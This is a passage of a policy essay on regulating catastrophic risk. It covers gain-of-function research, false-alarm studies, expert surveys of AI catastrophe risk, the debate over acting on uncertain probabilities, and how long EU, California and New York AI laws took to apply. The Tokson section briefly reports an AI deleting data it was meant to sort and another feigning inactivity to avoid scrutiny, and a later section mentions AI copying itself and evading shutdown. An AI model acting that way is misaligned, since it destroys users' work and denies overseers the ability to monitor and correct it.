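In 2011 two teams with NIH funding altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The unaltered virus had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Supporters say it helps them recognise dangerous mutations in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents say safer methods could do the same, and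 an escape from a lab could start a pandemic.

Flu researchers voluntarily paused gain-of-function experiments for a year from January 2012. The US government stopped funding some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, after unrelated accidents at federal laboratories added to concern. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review process at the health department. The White House had asked all federal agencies to create such a process, but no other agency did.

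A broader policy was due to begin in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. The officials took more than 14 months. Their replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, if this could seriously harm society. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition. An independent board must review borderline projects, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science money for up to five years.

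Fifteen years after the ferret experiments, the United States has a strict rule about public money but still no statute on the research itself. According to the policy, Congress would have to act to stop all such work. Institutions that take federal life-science funds must also report risky projects they fund from other sources, but the safeguards are only "strongly encouraged" for companies with no federal money. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the main exception, a programme that controls who may hold listed agents and toxins.

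The ban also covers harms well short of catastrophe. The policy's definition of serious harm includes a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and even trade losses in an important farm commodity. The American Society for Microbiology objects that such broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. A ban limited to work that could plausibly start a pandemic would keep most of the benefit and block less research.

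Nobody knows how much harm the timing has done. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such flu research in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied that with his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would be expected less than once in tens of billions of years. If he is right, the expected toll is less than one death a century, even if a pandemic would kill 100 million people.

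Better accident records would narrow that gap, but the United States has no single place that collects them, and many incidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened. Covid-19 hasn't settled the matter, because its origin is still disputed. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the minority thought a natural origin was equally possible. The United States still has no duty to report laboratory accidents to one national body, though such a duty would have been useful in 2011 whichever estimate was closer.

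### The search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of case studies, published in 2001 and 2013, are the best-known attempt to learn from past hazards. The first covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the gases that damage the ozone layer. In nearly every case, credible warnings came years or decades before effective action. The second adds leaded petrol and other cases. According to PreventionWeb, five of its case studies show the benefits of a quick response.

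The obvious criticism is that the editors chose their cases with hindsight. Fourteen histories in which the warning proved right can show why people ignored it, but not how often warnings prove right. The editors could have published the same fourteen chapters if officials had received 1,000 equally credible warnings and 986 had been wrong. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, acknowledge that the first volume contained only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received no suitable ones.

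Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for words such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They then checked each case against the findings of international scientific bodies, or of national bodies and journals where no international review existed. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later science gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk was absent.

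About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States, though some authors had dismissed it. In another third, the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, no government had acted, the critics had considered only part of the risk, or the dispute was about a trade-off between two risks. Only four were false alarms: a swine flu vaccination campaign, cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, limits on food irradiation, and extra planting to guard against a maize disease that did far less damage than feared.

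Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their study shows that critics of regulation often use the label "false alarm" carelessly. But its 88 cases came from critics' lists, most of them from a few books, rather than from a sample of precautionary laws, so the study doesn't measure how often precaution is mistaken.

The definition is also hard to meet. A costly rule against a real but trivial risk doesn't count as a false alarm, although such rules are a large part of what critics complain about. The scare over the measles vaccine and autism doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine, even though vaccination rates fell in Britain. Cases can also move out of the unsettled third. Hansen and Tickner put mobile phones and brain cancer there, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link.

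Swine flu is the most useful of the four cases for understanding catastrophic risk. In January 1976 a new virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country. The pandemic never came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the campaign because of reports linking it to a rare nerve disease. There were 107 cases and six deaths by mid-December.

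The 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million. The mild 1968 flu pandemic cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the campaign was worth its cost as long as the probability of a similar pandemic was above about 12 percent, ignoring inflation and the vaccine's injuries. The threat of a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 would have justified the campaign at a much lower probability. Hansen and Tickner reasonably doubt that the decision was wrong given the evidence available.

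Officials overlooked a better option. One scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine at once and storing it until the virus reappeared. Others thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed his idea. There was a strong case for starting production immediately, because it had a long lead time and did no harm if the alarm was false. Injecting 200 million people could hurt them, and at least part of that step could have waited for evidence that the virus was spreading.

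### What the historical record leaves out

People can study only histories in which someone survived, so no society has a record of its own extinction. Suppose the people on each of 1,000 planets adopt a technology with a 50 percent chance of wiping them out. About 500 planets will still have historians, all of whom could conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call this effect the "anthropic shadow".

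Humanity's long survival can still put an upper limit on the estimated risk from old dangers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) reason from some 200,000 years of human history that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They also argue that the selection effect is too weak to overturn this result. But the calculation only works for dangers that have been present throughout that history, and engineered viruses have existed for less than a century.

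Catastrophes that governments prevent are also hard to identify. Thalidomide is an exception because other countries approved the drug, so Americans could compare their 17 cases with thousands elsewhere. A disaster that would have reached every country provides no such comparison. If the laboratory precautions of the last fifteen years stopped a pandemic, the evidence would look the same as if no pandemic had been coming. This makes successful early laws look wasteful and lets supporters of early law claim successes that never happened.

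The histories of late law have a different bias, towards slow harms that leave institutions intact. Asbestos and lead did their damage over decades, while doctors, statisticians and courts kept working. Legislators could therefore act very late and still save most of the people not yet exposed. They would have much less time in a pandemic. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and by 11 March 2020 it had reports of Covid-19 from 114 countries.

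## Expert risk estimates and the dispute over waiting for better evidence

AI has never caused a catastrophe, so legislators can't estimate the risk of one from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, and have to ask people who study the technology. Several groups have surveyed large numbers of experts, but they have asked about different events: human extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity, or accidents that would kill 50 people.

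### Estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10 percent replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more.

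That question has no time frame, so nobody can turn the answer into a hazard rate. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks about a more precise event. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive, or roughly 800 million, died within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers assuming slow or rapid AI progress. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the answers without assuming either pace.

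| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe killing over 10 percent of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

To estimate r, the cut in yearly risk in the cost-of-delay formula, legislators need experts to compare the same future with and without protective measures. The gap between slow and rapid progress doesn't measure what a law could achieve, because a law might fail to slow AI down or might slow it in only one country.

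*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to this. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, with 272 participants in late 2025. They thought 18 of the 24 AI risks they rated each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, falling to five risks with practical safeguards in place. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

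The Delphi figures also look high beside the Forecasting Research Institute's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85 percent. The institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these estimates imply only about a 15 percent chance by 2031, for an event that could be much less deadly than the Delphi risks. The two panels could agree only if the 18 risks overlapped almost completely.

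Individual researchers have offered much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent, with no date attached, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk above 10 percent "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this accurately in its text, but its opening summary said "this decade". If the annual risk is constant, 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, while 10 percent by the end of 2030 is more than twice that.

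### Who answers, and what they are asked

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to self-selection, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend.

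The same bias could affect a survey that nine in ten researchers do not answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods seem less robust than they are.

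The sample may also be biased in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the sample is drawn from. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical than company staff about explosive progress. Company staff see the newest systems first, but they also chose to work on a technology they expected to be powerful, so it is hard to say whose estimates deserve more weight.

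### When dangerous AI might arrive

Surveys of arrival dates ask when AI will reach a certain level of ability, not whether it will then do harm. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the similar-sounding question of when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes an even larger gap of about 69 years in the previous survey, which AI Impacts can't fully explain.

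The Forecasting Research Institute uses a narrower definition of artificial general intelligence. A commercial system must outperform 90 percent of professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent of the 103 researchers in an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews thought artificial general intelligence already existed. Cybernews used a looser definition, a system that matches a well-trained person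 across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

Legislators should plan for a date earlier than the median. In the earlier example of a $100 trillion loss, the law had to be in force once the chance that the danger had begun passed 20 percent. If the danger begins with artificial general intelligence as the institute defines it, its experts' estimates reach that level in about 2039, because a quarter of 80 percent is 20 percent. Work on a law with a lead time of six years would then have to start in 2033, 17 years before the median date. It should start even earlier if less capable systems could already cause a catastrophe.

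### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

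A more recent forecast may also prove too cautious. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. In spring 2026 the institute's experts expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey had closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Since 2016, the AI Impacts researchers have moved their date for machines that outperform people at everything 19 years earlier.

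This record is a good reason for legislators to allow a larger margin of error when they calculate a starting date, but it doesn't show that the estimates of catastrophe are too low. A person can underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't cause a catastrophe. The tournament's organisers found little relation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk.

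Between 2022 and 2026, superforecasters' estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill over 10 percent of people by 2030 rose from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent. Over the same period, experts' estimate for 2100 fell by more than half, from 12 percent. The 2022 and 2026 panels had different members, so it isn't clear how many people changed their minds.

### The case against using the probabilities

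The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do. But extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and they think that nobody can infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of a highly intelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. There is no such theory of how AI companies, governments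 and future software will behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record of accurate predictions cannot show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. She would give a one-in-a-million event a 1 percent chance, exaggerating the risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show, by a common scoring method, that the other forecaster was better.

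They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring methods also impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to something that happens, which encourages them to estimate high. They trust superforecasters more than AI experts, although the superforecasters did worse on the mathematics question.

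For these reasons they reject restrictions on AI development. They say governments should instead choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because they think a democratic state should be able to justify restricting people's freedom to those people.

### Tokson's reply

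Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered them that September in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that the law has never required exact probabilities. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification with only rough estimates of the danger. He thinks much of existing law would be invalid if governments could not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. When the probability of a catastrophe is uncertain, he recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

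He also argues that the estimates have some basis. He divides human extinction by AI into three steps: someone builds a system more capable than people, its goals conflict with human interests, and it destroys or displaces humanity. Each step has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system that was supposed to sort data quickly instead deleted all of it, and another pretended to be inactive to avoid scrutiny. Invasive species have wiped out native ones, and since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. An expert can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results.

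The first half of this reply is stronger, because courts in the Lake Superior and leaded gasoline cases allowed regulators to act on a danger whose probability nobody had established. Tokson is less convincing when he relies on a majority of experts giving at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or its equivalent. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least that chance, depending on the wording, and in the later survey 51 percent did.

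His precedents show that each step could happen, which distinguishes AI from an invented disaster, but they don't provide a usable probability. If the evidence shows only that each of three steps has a chance between 10 and 90 percent, multiplying them gives a result anywhere between 0.1 and 73 percent. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that when the steps are this uncertain, the average probability can mislead, because a few very dangerous possibilities may account for most of it. His best estimate for a catastrophe from AI that people can't control is about 1.6 percent.

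### What the disagreement about numbers changes

How much this dispute matters depends on what a law costs. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 800 million people are a loss of $8,000 trillion. A law that costs $10 billion a year is then worth passing if it cuts the yearly risk of those deaths by at least 1 in 800,000. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,500, so the law would have to remove less than 1 percent of that risk. The required share is even smaller on the experts' higher estimate. A regulator therefore doesn't need to know which group is right to justify a law that would remove 1 percent of the risk.

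A near-total ban on AI development that cost $2 trillion a year would have to cut the yearly risk by 1 in 4,000, or 0.025 percentage points, to be worth its cost. It would achieve this under the experts' estimate if it removed a little over a third of the risk, but under the superforecasters' estimate it would fall short even if it removed all of it.

Like the record of false alarms, the unreliability of the estimates counts mainly against expensive laws, though it can undermine a cheap one too. If the true chance by 2030 were one in a million, even the $10 billion law would not be worth its cost, and no forecaster has a record good enough to rule that out. But one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor rightly objected that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is tiny, or in their claim that restrictions would increase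 it.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make society more resilient to many kinds of AI accident and make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. Later that year they wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes AI soon escaping human control. The two groups still disagreed about how fast AI would advance but agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting were worthwhile.

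### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts with the backing of some 30 governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, while waiting for more evidence could leave society unprepared for a serious risk.

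Waiting for better evidence helps only if that evidence would change someone's mind. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute tested this. It asked 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it to find the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the median sceptic still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent. The participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring the two groups closer together. The best one they found was whether independent testers would show that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, and they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

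The study had only 22 participants, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so it may not describe experts in general. But it suggests that a regulator who waits a few years may still face much the same disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A good deal of uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts came to agree.

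An accident short of catastrophe might be more persuasive than any test. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. They rated a smaller accident much more likely than a catastrophe, but their forecasts don't establish which would come first.

### Two papers on evidence-based policy

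Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that scientific understanding should guide AI law, and that the law should speed up the production of evidence. They want governments to encourage companies to test models before release and to publish more about their safety practices. They also want monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

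In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry about how people use the phrase "evidence-based". They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. A high standard of proof also favours action on risks that are easy to study over those that are new or hard to measure. And companies control much of the information that would show whether their AI is dangerous, so a regulator who waits for proof may be waiting for information they have no duty to disclose. The leaded petrol industry, for example, funded most of the research on its own product for forty years.

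The second paper lists 15 goals for laws that would produce evidence, including a register of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. These overlap heavily with what Bommasani and his colleagues recommend. The two papers disagree mainly about how dangerous the phrase is, and either would justify an early law that requires companies to disclose what they know.

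Neither settles how much evidence should be enough for a restriction. Enacted law has the same gap. Kolt and colleagues observe that the European Union can change the list of high-risk uses in its AI Act, but that it is unclear what information would lead it to do so. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to foresee everything tend to fail. But the uncertainty means that opponents of a restriction can always ask for another study. A legislature could limit this by deciding beforehand which test results would count.

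### How people respond to severity

Legislators and voters also have to react sensibly to the estimates, and psychological experiments suggest that they often won't. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical loss of $20 or a painful electric shock. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the loss and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, so making the frightening outcome 99 times more likely raised the payment by less than half. Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and thinks it leads governments to overreact to vivid dangers that are very unlikely.

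This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2018, the *Many Labs 2* project tested thousands of people in many countries with a related experiment from the same paper, which asked about a kiss from a film star instead of a shock. The project did not find the effect.

In other experiments, people responded too little to the number of victims. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics pointed out that the survey also described each number as a small percentage of the total bird population, so people may have seen little difference between them.

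David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found something similar with human lives. They asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People were judging the share of victims saved, so they required over ten times as many lives for the same money. A legislator who thinks this way might see little point in a law that cut the risk of a pandemic by 2 percent, even though it could save more people on average than a law that eliminated a rare disease.

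Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people in Britain and the United States to compare a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. Most thought the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent was worse than the step from 80 to 100 percent. Only about a quarter thought the second step was worse, but about three-quarters did when they read that the survivors would go on to build a very good world.

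The majority compared the deaths correctly, since the first step kills four times as many people as the second, but they left out later generations and the chance to recover. A legislature that reasons the same way will treat extinction as only slightly worse than a disaster humanity could recover from, and may allow too small a margin of safety against it.

AI researchers worry most about familiar harms. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 percent said AI making false information easier to spread warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. This may be reasonable, because fake videos already exist and powerful AI with badly set goals may never appear. But legislators who rank dangers by how many experts worry about them will put false information first, regardless of how many people each danger could kill.

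## How fast law has responded to advanced AI

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York passed laws on frontier AI while experts still disagreed about how dangerous it is. The dates in those laws show how long lead times are in practice. In 2026, AI systems began breaking into other organisations' computers, which tested how quickly governments respond after something has gone wrong.

### From proposal to enforceable duty

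The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over 39 months later, and most of its duties begin after that date.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Duties begin | Months from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 45 |
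| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 51 (63 to enforcement) |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 87 |
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | Added during negotiations that ended in May 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | About 7, counted from the May agreement |
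| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

The duties on general-purpose models matter most for catastrophic risk. Companies that build the most advanced models must tell the European Commission about them, and must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks the models pose. For the first year the Commission could only discuss compliance with the companies. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers it has had since 2 August 2026: to demand information, test a model, require safety measures, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

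California moved much faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added its main duties that July. Developers had to meet them less than six months after they were proposed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Much of the difference in speed comes from how much each law tries to do. The AI Act applies in 27 countries and covers AI in toys, lifts, hiring, policing and border control, while SB 53 mainly requires a few large companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A government can therefore start late on a law with light duties and still have it ready in time, but it has to begin years earlier if it expects to need a broad system of inspection.

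### Legislation and doubling times

METR found that the length of software task the best AI models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would have doubled between five and six times in the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal in April 2021 and its entry into force in August 2024. If the best model could complete a one-minute task at the start of that period, the best model at the end could complete one of about 48 minutes.

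Growth has since sped up. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to four months. These rates imply six to eight doublings in the two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. By this measure, AI improved more in those two years than while legislators were writing the Act. At a four-month doubling time, there were three doublings in the 12 months that SB 53 took and five or six in the 22 months that the RAISE Act took.

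A model that can complete software tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. The risk of catastrophe might hardly change over several doublings in task length and then jump when a model acquires one particular skill. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026.

A fixed computing threshold ages quickly, as Dickinson and Frazier complain, but a duty to report serious incidents applies as well to next year's model as to this year's, so a law does not lose half its value each time AI capability doubles. The measured response time also depends on when the counting starts. California's response took 23 months counting from the bill the governor vetoed, and under six counting from the July 2025 amendments.

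The comparison does show that legislators have to write rules for systems that nobody has tested yet. If a law takes two years to take effect, its drafters can examine today's models, but the law will apply to models several doublings further on. That is a reason to specify what companies must find out and disclose, and to be wary of writing today's technical details into a statute.

### What Europe's early start achieved

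Critics of early law can find support in the history of the EU's AI Act. Dickinson warns that regulators end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". The Commission's original proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. Parliament added its own rules for such models in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. If the EU had passed the original proposal within a year, it would have had an elaborate AI law with no specific rules for the models that now cause most concern about catastrophe.

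But the early start also gave legislators a bill to amend. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began 63 months after the original proposal. If the Commission had started from nothing in December 2022 and gone at the same pace, those powers would have begun in March 2028, about 19 months later. A separate law on general-purpose models alone might have gone faster, as California's did, so the early start probably saved at most 19 months.

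The postponed duties are better evidence for the critics. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were all late. The legislators thought that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs unjustifiably. The EU had promised companies detailed standards and then failed to produce them on time, which is the kind of trouble Dickinson expects from ambitious statutes about new technology.

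A later start wouldn't necessarily have helped, because someone would still have had to write the standards and set up the authorities. Changing the law also caused some delay. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Estonia still had no oversight system in November 2026, and that its justice minister partly blamed the EU for amending the rules while Estonia was preparing to apply them.

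The EU postponed these duties much faster than it had created them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The process took eight months and ended six days before the first of the postponed duties would have applied. Moving a date is easier than writing a new law, and legislators work faster when a deadline is close.

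Postponement can also exempt some systems permanently. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date must meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly. This applies to the whole product line, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling that design afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Sixteen more months of sales will leave more old designs in use, which is the entrenchment Collingridge warned about.

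The postponement matters less for catastrophic risk than the headlines suggested, because it covers systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, which could do serious harm but mostly not on a catastrophic scale. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, which began on schedule. It identifies staffing as the bigger concern, citing a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, had 145 people for all its tasks, including 38 in its AI safety team.

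The same amendments also include an example of reactive law working well. People were already using AI to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent, and negotiators added a ban on AI systems that produce such images. They agreed on the text on 7 May 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta that day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. The harm was terrible for its victims, but it was visible and easy to describe, so legislators knew what to prohibit without having to forecast anything.

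### The year after California's veto

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that used more than a certain amount of computing power and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes. That threshold is far below a catastrophic risk as defined here. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

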